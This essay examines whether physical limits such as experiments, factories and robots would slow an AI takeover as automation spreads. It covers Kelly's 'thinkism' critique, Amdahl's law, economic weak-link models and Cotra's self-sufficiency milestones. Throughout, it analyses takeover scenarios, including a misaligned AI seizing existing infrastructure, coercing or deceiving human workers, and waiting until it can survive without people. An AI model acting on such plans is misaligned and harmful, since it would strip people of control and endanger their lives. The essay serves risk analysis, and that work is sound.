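# Whether physical limits on AI power weaken as the economy automates

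## The argument from physical limits and why its strength may depend on the date

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A small example would be a hospital booking system that is meant to shorten waiting times and learns to cancel the appointments of patients who would wait longest. Few people would fear it much, because staff can notice the cancellations and switch it off. Many AI safety researchers worry about a much larger case, a takeover in which AI systems gain control that people can no longer reverse. This would be like a shop owner letting her manager hold the keys, the bank login and the supplier contracts, then finding when they quarrel that she cannot dismiss him.

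A common reason for not worrying about AI takeover is that an AI system is software, and to change anything in the world it needs experiments, factories, vehicles and repairs. These take time and, at present, a great deal of human labour. Each is a potential physical bottleneck, a step in the material world that limits how fast a plan can proceed, however good the thinking behind it. The best-known version of the argument comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, who criticised the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems and called it "thinkism".

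### What Kelly argued

Kelly wrote *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, in response to the idea of the Singularity. Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil expected a smarter-than-human AI to design a still smarter one, and so on, until AI had solved the remaining scientific problems in quick succession, by 2045 at the latest. Kelly saw nothing in the universe or in the human mind that ruled out a machine as smart as a person, and he thought it very possible that one would appear by 2045. But he disagreed about what would follow. If people recognised such an AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

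Kelly's reason was that believers in the Singularity confuse intelligence with work. His usual example is ageing. Nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because the data needed to settle the question do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and on living things those take at least days, and more often months or years. He says the same of cancer. He also argues that no AI could produce working fusion in a day by thinking over every past nuclear experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In a shorter essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that cleverness is overrated even within science, where the most imaginative people often succeed when the smartest don't, and where success sometimes goes to whoever keeps repeating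 the experiment until it works.

Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that simulation doesn't free an AI from the pace of physical experiments. He pointed out that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so somebody still has to check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Putting the missing detail back slows the simulation down, and he expected a model of every molecule in a human body to run slower than the body. A reader of Kelly's Substack reissue of *Thinkism* objected that scientists already use "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is thinking. The objection is fair up to a point, but Kelly had already granted that simulations help weed out bad ideas, and the reader conceded that a model won't cover everything.

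Kelly wrote that the physical world "will often set" the pace of AIs' innovations. He expected AI to speed up science significantly and denied only that discovery would become instant. That claim is modest and hard to dispute, but the advice he drew from it, "you can relax", goes much further.

### From "no sudden leap" to "no sudden takeover"

The 2008 essay is not about danger at all. What Kelly thought would fail to arrive overnight were benefits: immortality, brain upgrades, personal nanotechnology. Readers soon stretched the point. In a short blog note, Porcino, in *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, took Kelly to have shown that a super-smart AI can't "think its way to taking over the world". By 2017 Kelly had made the same move himself. He opened with the question audiences most often put to him, whether AIs will take our jobs and resources and leave humans extinct, and he listed thinkism among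 five unsupported assumptions behind the takeover scenario. (He also allowed that he could be wrong, and put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero".)

The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He wrote that even an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He supported this by quoting the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip and then has to wait for fabrication plants, imported materials and power stations before it can run on one.

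People warning about AI had partly invited this reply by tying the danger to an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, said that the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". If the explosion causes the catastrophe, an argument against the explosion also seems to be an argument against the catastrophe. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI and extinction, still attributes much of a smarter-than-human AI's power to new science and technology.

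"No sudden leap" is still a different claim from "no sudden takeover". The first is about how fast people or machines can make new discoveries, while the second is about who controls things, most of which may already exist. A general can seize a capital without any new discoveries, using troops, trucks and a radio station that the state paid for years earlier. Naam's chip plants are a good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly make itself smarter, but they have no bearing on whether an AI that already ran the plants could keep them from their owners.

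Kelly and Pinker can get from one claim to the other only by also assuming that a takeover requires things the AI would have to discover or build after the conflict began. That assumption may well be true today, but it depends on what equipment the world has, which changes, rather than on the nature of intelligence.

A takeover also need not be sudden. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change the outcome, and that this may come years before AIs visibly rule. In one of his examples, the AIs are weak and narrow, but they are embedded in the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to keep them out of positions of power. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to this example because it involves no scientific leap.

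### Three replies

The earliest reply to Kelly is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. *Think Twice* (2013), a long rejoinder, cites cases where the evidence or materials were available for centuries before anyone put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, for example, but the first historic flight came in 1783. On this view, a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It could also run them in parallel and on a tiny scale, as screening robots already do when they test 1,536 compounds at once using 23 nanolitres of each. However, the ten-to-a-thousand ratio is illustrative rather than measured, and running a million cell cultures side by side does not make any one of them grow faster. The reply also depends on hardware more than it first appears to, because filling warehouses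 with screening robots requires making robots cheaply and in bulk.

Other writers answer that an AI could get people to do the physical work. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a plan in which an AI works out which DNA sequences will produce the proteins it wants, emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to mix the vials. Kelly quoted a similar story in 2008 as an example of thinkism. His criticism of the science is reasonable, because the AI in his version finishes it in a few hours. The hiring is easier to believe, since people take instructions from strangers for money every day and most never ask what the work is for. But people can also refuse, talk to each other or call the police, so a plan that needs thousands of helpers works only if nearly all of them continue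 not to notice or not to mind.

The third reply is that the physical world is itself automating. Kelly's birthday scenario moved the AI forward to 2045 but left everything around it roughly as it was in 2008. Whether "not much" happens the following day depends on what machinery exists by then and on who or what is running it. A more recent argument against takeover also depends on an unstated date. In the newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee observed that few if any robots have the dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A reader answered, "That is all due to change soon." The reader may be wrong about "soon", but Lee's claim can be correct in one year and false in another.

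*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note and holds with low confidence, describes how the physical economy might automate. AI systems would begin by directing human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. Forethought guesses that this, together with better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold. As human labour reached its limits, robots and other machines under AI direction would take over more of the work until they could do all of it, including making more robots. The motives would be cheap goods, relief from hunger and disease, and military rivalry between states. Forethought also links this automation to AI takeover, since many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity depend on its control of new physical infrastructure.

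This third reply can be true even if the other two fail. Even if a superhuman AI needed as many experiments as a human laboratory does, and no human helped it once a conflict began, the machines that people had already built for their own purposes would still be there, and the results of past experiments would still be on file. How long physical limits protect anyone therefore depends mainly on automation, and the argument from automation deserves a more exact statement than a newsletter comment can give it.

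### The argument in steps

An actuator is any machine that turns a signal into physical action, such as a garage door motor, a robot arm, a valve or a laboratory instrument. Discussions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually focus on what a system can do by thinking, not on bodies. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* warns against concluding that such a system could not act physically, because people already operate factories, direct air traffic and perform surgery from a distance, and an AI with suitable actuators could do the same.

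Work is AI-directed when an AI system chooses the steps, whether machines or people carry them out. A courier who makes deliveries in the order an AI picked is doing AI-directed work. A dishwasher running the cycle its owner selected is automated but not AI-directed.

The physical delay is the time a misaligned AI would still need, from a given date, to obtain the physical means it lacks. Someone without an oven who decides on Monday to sell bread has months of work ahead, while someone who already manages a bakery for an absent owner can sell bread on Tuesday, regardless of how clever either of them is.

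With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies and governments automate laboratories, factories and transport for ordinary reasons, such as cost and competition, before any conflict of aims between people and AI comes to light.
2. AI systems come to direct a large share of this work, because they do it better or more cheaply than people.
3. By the time a misaligned AI is able to use such machinery against people's wishes, the machinery it would need already exists and is within its reach.

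Most of the delay Kelly relied on has already passed when the conflict starts, and the remaining physical delay is short.

The claim about ordinary automation requires only buyers who want cheaper warehouses, not a scheming AI. It is uncertain how far such automation can go. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even ideal software would leave today's robots unable to do everything people do, partly because robot hands have trouble matching the combined strength and precision of human hands. A commenter on Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, an essay on why the gains from added intelligence level off, raised the opposite possibility, that robots are limited more by intelligence than by hardware. In that case, smarter AI should speed up robotics almost as much as it speeds up everything else. Better evidence on robots could settle this factual dispute.

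AI may take over the direction of machinery more slowly than it gains the ability to do so. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to go from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. These are one writer's guesses about office work. Mines and ports could easily take longer because they need physical construction first. If a dangerous AI appeared early in that gap, little machinery would be under AI direction, and Kelly's argument would still have most of its force.

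The third premise matters most, and it contains two separate claims. The first is that the machinery will exist before the AI that would misuse it. The second is that the AI could use the machinery without people stopping it. A factory with no workers on the floor may still be useless to a misaligned AI if a few technicians outside can and would cut its power. The phrase "the machinery it would need" also doesn't specify how much machinery is enough, which matters because one repair job that no machine can do might hold up all the rest.

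Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the delays people have already waited out, for the factories they have finished and the experiments they have run. If a takeover required new biology, Kelly's slow cell would be as slow in 2045 as it was in 2008, and an AI that controlled every laboratory on Earth would still have to wait for it.

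## Sorting the physical limits by what automation does to them

Cells that take a day to divide and a shortage of laboratory technicians can both delay a new drug, but robots only help with the shortage. Kelly's examples mix delays that automation can remove with delays it can't, so estimating how much protection they give in a particular year requires separating the two. Most delays have one of five causes: too little human labour or skill, missing equipment, missing materials or energy, processes that no machine can speed up, and the need for permission.

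Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei offers an alternative list in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, he names five things that limit how far intelligence can speed up progress: experiments take time, some data don't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. Complexity and physical law mostly determine whether a project can work at all. More robots change neither, so the classification in this section, which is about delay, leaves them out.

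### What automation does to each kind

Suppose a refinery pump breaks and only a trained fitter can repair it. Automation removes this limit once a robot can do the repair. It can weaken the limit earlier, because an AI that sees through a headset camera can talk an untrained person through the job. Forethought expects this kind of guided work to come before robots.

Automation can shorten the delay caused by missing equipment but can't eliminate it. A company that wants to make chips but has no chip plant must build one, which takes years. Automated diggers, welders and cranes can shorten the build by working through the night, and a large enough fleet can build several plants in parallel, but the company still can't make any chips until the first plant is finished.

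Automation also speeds up the supply of materials and energy, since robots can mine copper and lay cables, but only as long as there is copper to mine. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, doubt that this will stop growth soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that isn't rising appreciably, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. These figures suggest that the world's total supply is ample, but a project that needs ten tonnes of refined copper within a week still depends on who already has some.

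Another physical limit is the time that some processes take. Concrete has to cure, cells have to grow, and a drug trial that measures survival after a year takes a year. Automation doesn't shorten each wait, but it lets many waits run in parallel, so a laboratory with a thousand incubators can test a thousand variants in the time it takes to test one. This doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the one before, as when the second dose depends on what the first one did. Better methods can shorten some waits. Factories that cast concrete parts use heat to cure them sooner, and a trial that can measure an early sign of recovery needn't wait for the final outcome.

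Permission covers building permits, operating licences and a bank's approval of a large payment. An AI can fill in the forms faster, but automation does not affect the decision itself. A misaligned AI also has less reason to respect this limit than any other. If it ignores the rules, it is delayed only where somebody checks, such as a guard at the gate or a bank that blocks the transfer.

### Waits that somebody else has already served

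A restaurant that wants a two-year-old cheese on Friday can buy one from a cheese shop. Nobody has found a way to age the cheese faster, but the restaurant doesn't have to wait, because a cheesemaker put one in a cellar two years ago for her own commercial reasons.

With all five kinds of limit, work that is already finished can spare a later user the wait. Once a company has built a chip plant, whoever controls it afterwards doesn't have to wait years for construction. A running power station, a warehouse full of copper and a licensed transport firm also save their next user a wait. Automation can therefore shorten the physical delay without speeding up the underlying processes, such as cell growth.

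But suppose the restaurant wants a cheese that nobody has made before. It has to wait two years for the cheese to age, even though the cellar is ready and the cheesemaker can start this afternoon. The cellar is general capacity, meaning equipment, energy and organisation that people can put to a new use. An aged cheese is a specific result, and having one doesn't help much if you wanted another.

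The same split applies to industry and science. Lorries that carry furniture can carry generators, and a laboratory that grows cells for one customer can grow them for another. But a finished trial of one drug leaves the safety of another mostly unknown, and a crash test of one car doesn't show how another will crumple. There are intermediate cases. Engineers measured the strength of common steels long ago and can use the figures for every new bridge, while a plant built to bottle milk can't make chips however much capacity it has. A practical test is to ask what somebody would have to build or measure again if the purpose changed.

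The physical delay in a takeover therefore depends on how novel the plan is. A plan that uses existing vehicles, power stations and communication networks for roughly what they already do requires little further waiting, because nearly all the time needed to develop and build them has already passed. A plan that relies on a new organism or a new material can use an existing laboratory but still requires time for development. This would give an AI that wanted to act quickly a reason to choose the less inventive plan, the kind that Kelly's argument covers least well.

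### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives the effect of speeding up some parts of a project and not others. Suppose a project takes T days and a share p of that time goes on one kind of work. If that work becomes s times faster, it takes p × T / s days instead of p × T. Adding up all the kinds of work gives the new length:

new length = T × (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

The speed-up is the old length divided by the new one, so T cancels:

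speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

If a share p of a project's time can't be shortened, the project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/p, even if everything else takes no time. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting can't become more than ten times faster unless the wait gets shorter.

The formula takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967), who made the argument in words, without an equation, while he worked at IBM. He was arguing against the hope that many processors side by side would make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data "housekeeping", which had to run one after another. He thought that a special-purpose machine might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would cap the gain at five to seven times. (A share of 20% gives a cap of exactly five.)

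The numbers in this example are made up. A project takes 1,000 days, of which 600 go to thinking and coordination, 300 to handling things, and 100 to waiting. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Thinking and coordination | Handling | Waiting | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 6 | 300 | 100 | 406 | 2.5 |
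| Handling 10 times faster | 6 | 30 | 100 | 136 | 7.4 |
| 80 waiting days served beforehand | 6 | 30 | 20 | 56 | 17.9 |

Kelly's point holds up well when only the thinking gets faster. An AI that thought infinitely fast would save just six more days, and more than a year of physical work would remain. Faster handling weakens the point and makes waiting a larger share of the project, up from a tenth of the original to about three quarters of the 136-day version. Doing 80 days of the waiting beforehand would have cut the original project by only 8%, but it cuts the 136-day version by 59%. With none of the waiting done beforehand, even infinitely fast thinking and handling would leave a 100-day project, longer than the 56 days in the last row.

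So finished work becomes more valuable as machines get faster. I trust that pattern more than any of the totals, because the formula makes two assumptions that don't hold for real projects.

The table's figures hold only if the steps happen one after another and the amount of work stays the same. If engineers already design the next part while the concrete cures, faster design saves less time than the table suggests. But if better thinking also halves the number of trials, as *Think Twice* suggested it might, handling and waiting fall by half too, and the second row drops from 406 days to 206.

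Larger projects complicate the formula further. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a caption in a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that scaling up the problem makes the sequential part negligible, so large numbers of processors become very efficient. Similarly, a laboratory that adds incubators gets more results each month, but it doesn't get the first result any sooner, which may be what matters to someone with a deadline.

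### The economists' version

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole countries using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Tea and coffee have a high elasticity for most drinkers, while left and right shoes have an elasticity of about zero. When the elasticity between tasks is below one, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links because the slowest one limits total output.

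In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the US economy on this idea. Output depends on a fixed set of tasks, and firms give a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity between tasks, σ, of 0.3 rather than measuring it, but they base it on studies of how easily equipment replaces workers, which mostly find values below one. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. We would expect such a fall if cheap computing can't substitute for everything else.

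Their simplest exercise asks what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by this factor:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.3, the exponent is about 0.43. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinite software would raise output by roughly 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). By the same formula, infinite productivity in tasks that make up half of all costs would raise output by 35%. For tasks that make up 95% of costs, it would multiply output by 3.6, and for 99%, by about 7. The limit disappears only when the last task is automated. Until then, the machines' products become so cheap that nearly all the cost ends up in whatever people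 still do.

Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is 0.5. The exponent is then 1 and the gain is 1 / (1 − s), which is what Amdahl's formula gives when a share s of a project takes no time. If σ is 0.3, the economy gains less than that for the same s.

For the historical part, Jones and Tonetti used US data on private business from 1950 to 2023 and on several industries over shorter periods. No dataset records which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how automated each had been in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950,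 at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for) would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The argument that weak links hold back output doesn't depend on the estimates being right, but any claim about how quickly the links will disappear does.

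Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, not a forecast. The estimates are still changing, and the February draft put the 2060 gain at 19% rather than the March version's 13%.

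Critics mostly accept the weak-link argument but dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the money is. The objection is good, but companies have long had the same incentive. Amdahl said of bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Jones, in slides for a May 2026 talk, gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

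Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The formula supports this, because the model's limit comes from people improving slowly at the tasks they keep. The paper attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work.

### Whether the model applies to a single project

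Total output includes everything people pay for, but a takeover plan needs only a small part of it. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for decades: helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep a power station running would need the rewiring and perhaps the negotiation. It could do without the other tasks, however large their share of the economy.

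Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires workers. The stock of machines then grows quickly even though a labour shortage limits what households can buy. In that case, living standards would be a poor measure of how close machines are to independence.

Yearly output also doesn't reliably show how long a delay is. A cheesemaker with a full cellar can sell two-year-old cheese every week, so the two-year wait hardly shows in her annual sales, but someone who needs a new kind of cheese still has to wait two years. A model of yearly output can therefore miss a wait that would stop a particular plan, and it can also count slow tasks that the plan doesn't involve. Neither slow nor fast growth establishes how long the physical delay is.

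The habit of looking for the slowest essential step does carry over, because a single project also has weak links, and one missing part can stop it completely. But the planner chooses the project. If one plan needs a year-long trial and another needs only lorries and radios, the trial protects nobody, because the planner can choose the second plan. The relevant delay is that of the quickest plan that would work, which is hard for outsiders to identify.

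Weak links can make some kinds of harm easier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can cause great harm. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack needs far fewer steps than building a bank or a laboratory.

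Controlling a port takes more than the ability to damage it, however. An AI that only wanted to close the port could disable its cranes. If it needed the port to keep working, it would also need electricity, spare parts and someone or something to repair the cranes, and losing any of these could stop the port.

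## Deciding how much automation would be enough

The claim that the physical bottleneck on a takeover has gone is incomplete until somebody specifies the outcome. An AI that wanted to do without people would need far more machinery than one that wanted to give them orders.

Forecasts can seem to conflict for this reason. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed development down. Also in 2026, Timothy B. Lee put the chance of AI that could manage without people within twenty years at less than 10%. Christiano and Lee may well disagree about AI, but these forecasts don't show it, because an AI could overthrow a government while still needing people to staff the power stations.

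### AI that could survive without any people

The strictest threshold comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, wanted a milestone that people would find harder to water down than AGI. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly dropped dead. (She noted that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI the year before.)

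The word "indefinitely" makes this very demanding. Machines wear out, so the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. To multiply, they might at first make their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need more chips, which means mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching them, and putting up new buildings and power stations. In the long run they would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran short and cope with the pollution from their own industry. A data centre with solar panels and a robot that changes the fuses would not qualify, because these would only delay its failure.

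*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical model of robot populations, captures the growth part of this test in a "production-feedback number", which works much like the reproduction number of a disease. In the model, robot production starts to sustain itself when this number reaches one. If a million robots can make only 900,000 replacements before they wear out, about 350,000 remain after ten generations, but if they can make 1.1 million, the population grows to about 2.6 million. Reaching one does not mean that robots outnumber people, which also depends on how many robots there were to begin with and how long the growth lasts. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of self-sufficiency. A billion robots that all need a bearing only people can make are less self-sufficient than a small fleet that can make all its own parts.

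Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems run as well as what they could run. Suppose an AI knows how to operate robots that repair a power grid, but people still do the repairs and nobody has built the robots. If everyone died, the grid would start to fail even though the AI knew how to repair it. Cotra allows that the AI might find some creative way out, but she doesn't count it as self-sufficient for having the skill alone. This seems the right choice for estimating the physical delay, because the AI Kelly described has plenty of skill but no machinery.

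She also expects the distinction not to matter for long. Once AIs can handle every step of their own production, she thinks AI companies, chip plants and the firms that equip chip plants will race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If some supplier lagged, AI companies could take over its work themselves. She calls this an open research question, and it is the least secure part of her case. A copper mine or a valve manufacturer has hundreds of other customers and may be in no hurry to automate, even though AI companies are keen to automate their own programming.

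An AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would be "taking themselves down with us", as Cotra puts it. This gives an AI a reason to wait until it reaches the threshold, but only if it wants to survive and judges its own position correctly. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or that underestimated how much it relied on a few thousand technicians, could still cause a catastrophe before then and stop working a few months later.

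AI systems may not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra finds it plausible that they could gain firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical jobs, then use that control to get the missing machinery built, partly by manipulating or coercing people. In that case, physical limits would keep people alive for some years after they had lost any say in what happened.

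### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones for the automation of any sector. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output.

Farming is highly mechanized but has not reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. If farmers kept working but lost their machines, Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines. A sector can therefore depend on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people.

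The table describes an imaginary farm that produces 100 tonnes when people and machines work together. All the figures except the zero are made up.

| Stage | Machines alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 2 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Parity | 6 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 105 tonnes | 5 tonnes |

Parity is far from independence, since the machines on this farm reach it when losing the people would still destroy 94% of the harvest. Cotra had earlier used a stricter test for "full automation" of AI research, which required that firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%. Her example of supremacy is chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible for a given sum would use computers alone, because a human partner can do no better than agree with every move.

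Cotra applies the milestones to two kinds of work that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI research means designing better AI systems. AI production covers the chips, chip plants, chipmaking equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run those systems. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked to learn that it already had. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which would put supremacy in AI research about five years away.

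She expects AI production to come later, because it depends on putting AI into enough workplaces and making enough actuators for it to operate. Her closest estimate of when AI production would reach adequacy is her forecast for self-sufficient AI, which she thinks might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She argues that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a wholly automated military and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. All of these dates are one forecaster's guesses, and they assume that AIs developed through automated research would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

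The milestone that matters for human extinction is adequacy in AI production, and outsiders could easily miss it. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AIs when they first became barely able to do it, and the same goes for chip plants. If machines could run a plant on their own at only 2% of its normal output, the owner would keep the staff, and the payroll wouldn't change when the plant reached adequacy. The number of people in a factory reflects how useful they are to its owner, so it wouldn't reveal whether machines could keep the factory running without them.

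Checking sectors one at a time can make an economy look more self-sufficient than it is. A mine might run without miners as long as people elsewhere make tyres for its trucks, and the tyre factory might run without workers as long as people repair its power supply. Each would count as automated when checked alone, but both would stop if everybody disappeared. To be self-sufficient, the whole supply chain must be able to run without people at the same time, including suppliers that people don't usually think of as part of the AI industry.

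### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee debated how soon the whole chain could pass. Cotra repeated her forecast that this would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median was fifty years. He gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

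Lee relied mainly on his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch, and he had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to spread slowly too, taking another ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

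Cotra answered that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are not very useful mostly because they lack intelligence, so better AI would improve existing robots. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands and durability, and he worries that much of the know-how in chip plants exists only in the heads of their staff. But according to Cotra, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. So the gap of forty years or more between their medians is mostly about machinery and its spread, where Cotra's decision to count deployment makes a difference.

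Lee and Cotra also disagree about what companies will want. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while firms hire a person for the remainder, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Once that arrangement makes money, an owner has little reason to pay for a machine that does the last 1%. This is the weak-link problem again, and a good reason to expect the economy to reach the strictest threshold late. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn the leftover tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code.

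She also thinks that very capable AI might invent a different technology for producing itself, and so never need hundreds of millions of robots. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but suspects it could take decades. Robot sales wouldn't measure progress toward such a technology, so Lee's long forecast is more reliable for robots than for self-sufficiency in general.

Neither forecast comes from a model or a measurement. Lee said it was hard to put a number on his, and Cotra said she would want to learn more about the physical limits of robots. Their reasons are more useful than the years they named for judging the danger at a particular date, because anyone can check whether robots are getting cheaper, lasting longer and taking over the last awkward tasks.

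### AI that needs a small number of people

During the conversation Cotra proposed a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand people could sustain by doing unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that something of this kind could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand.

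Cotra and Lee differed partly because they had different things in mind. Cotra was imagining millions of robots, with people only filling the gaps, as in today's almost fully automated factories where somebody still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still said no. People mine, cut timber, climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables, and these jobs are scattered all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. A hundred sites that each need somebody for 1% of the time add up to one full-time job, but one worker can't do it if the sites are on five continents.

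This is a strong objection to the figure of a thousand, at least for an economy like today's. It is weaker for an AI population that cares more about independence than cost. Today's supply chains are spread out because that is cheap, and such a population might manage with fewer products from fewer places. Nobody has worked out how far such a chain could shrink. Lee was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, and Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. They roughly agree about the present but disagree about how far the number can fall before robots can do everything.

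The number of people AIs still need matters because it affects how well those people could resist. Cotra argued that once AIs needed only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough. To keep ten million people, about the population of Portugal, at work against their wishes, an AI would need something closer to a state.

The workers' skills matter as well as their number. If the AI has all the knowledge and the workers only do manual tasks, it can replace anyone who walks out with almost anyone else. But if only forty engineers understand a machine that every chip plant needs, they can stop production by refusing to work, even if millions of other people would cooperate. A count of workers should therefore also record how long it would take to replace them. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI production chain, including the people, machines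 and power plants each step requires, and track how the number of people changes each year. Such a map would be more useful for setting this threshold than another forecast.

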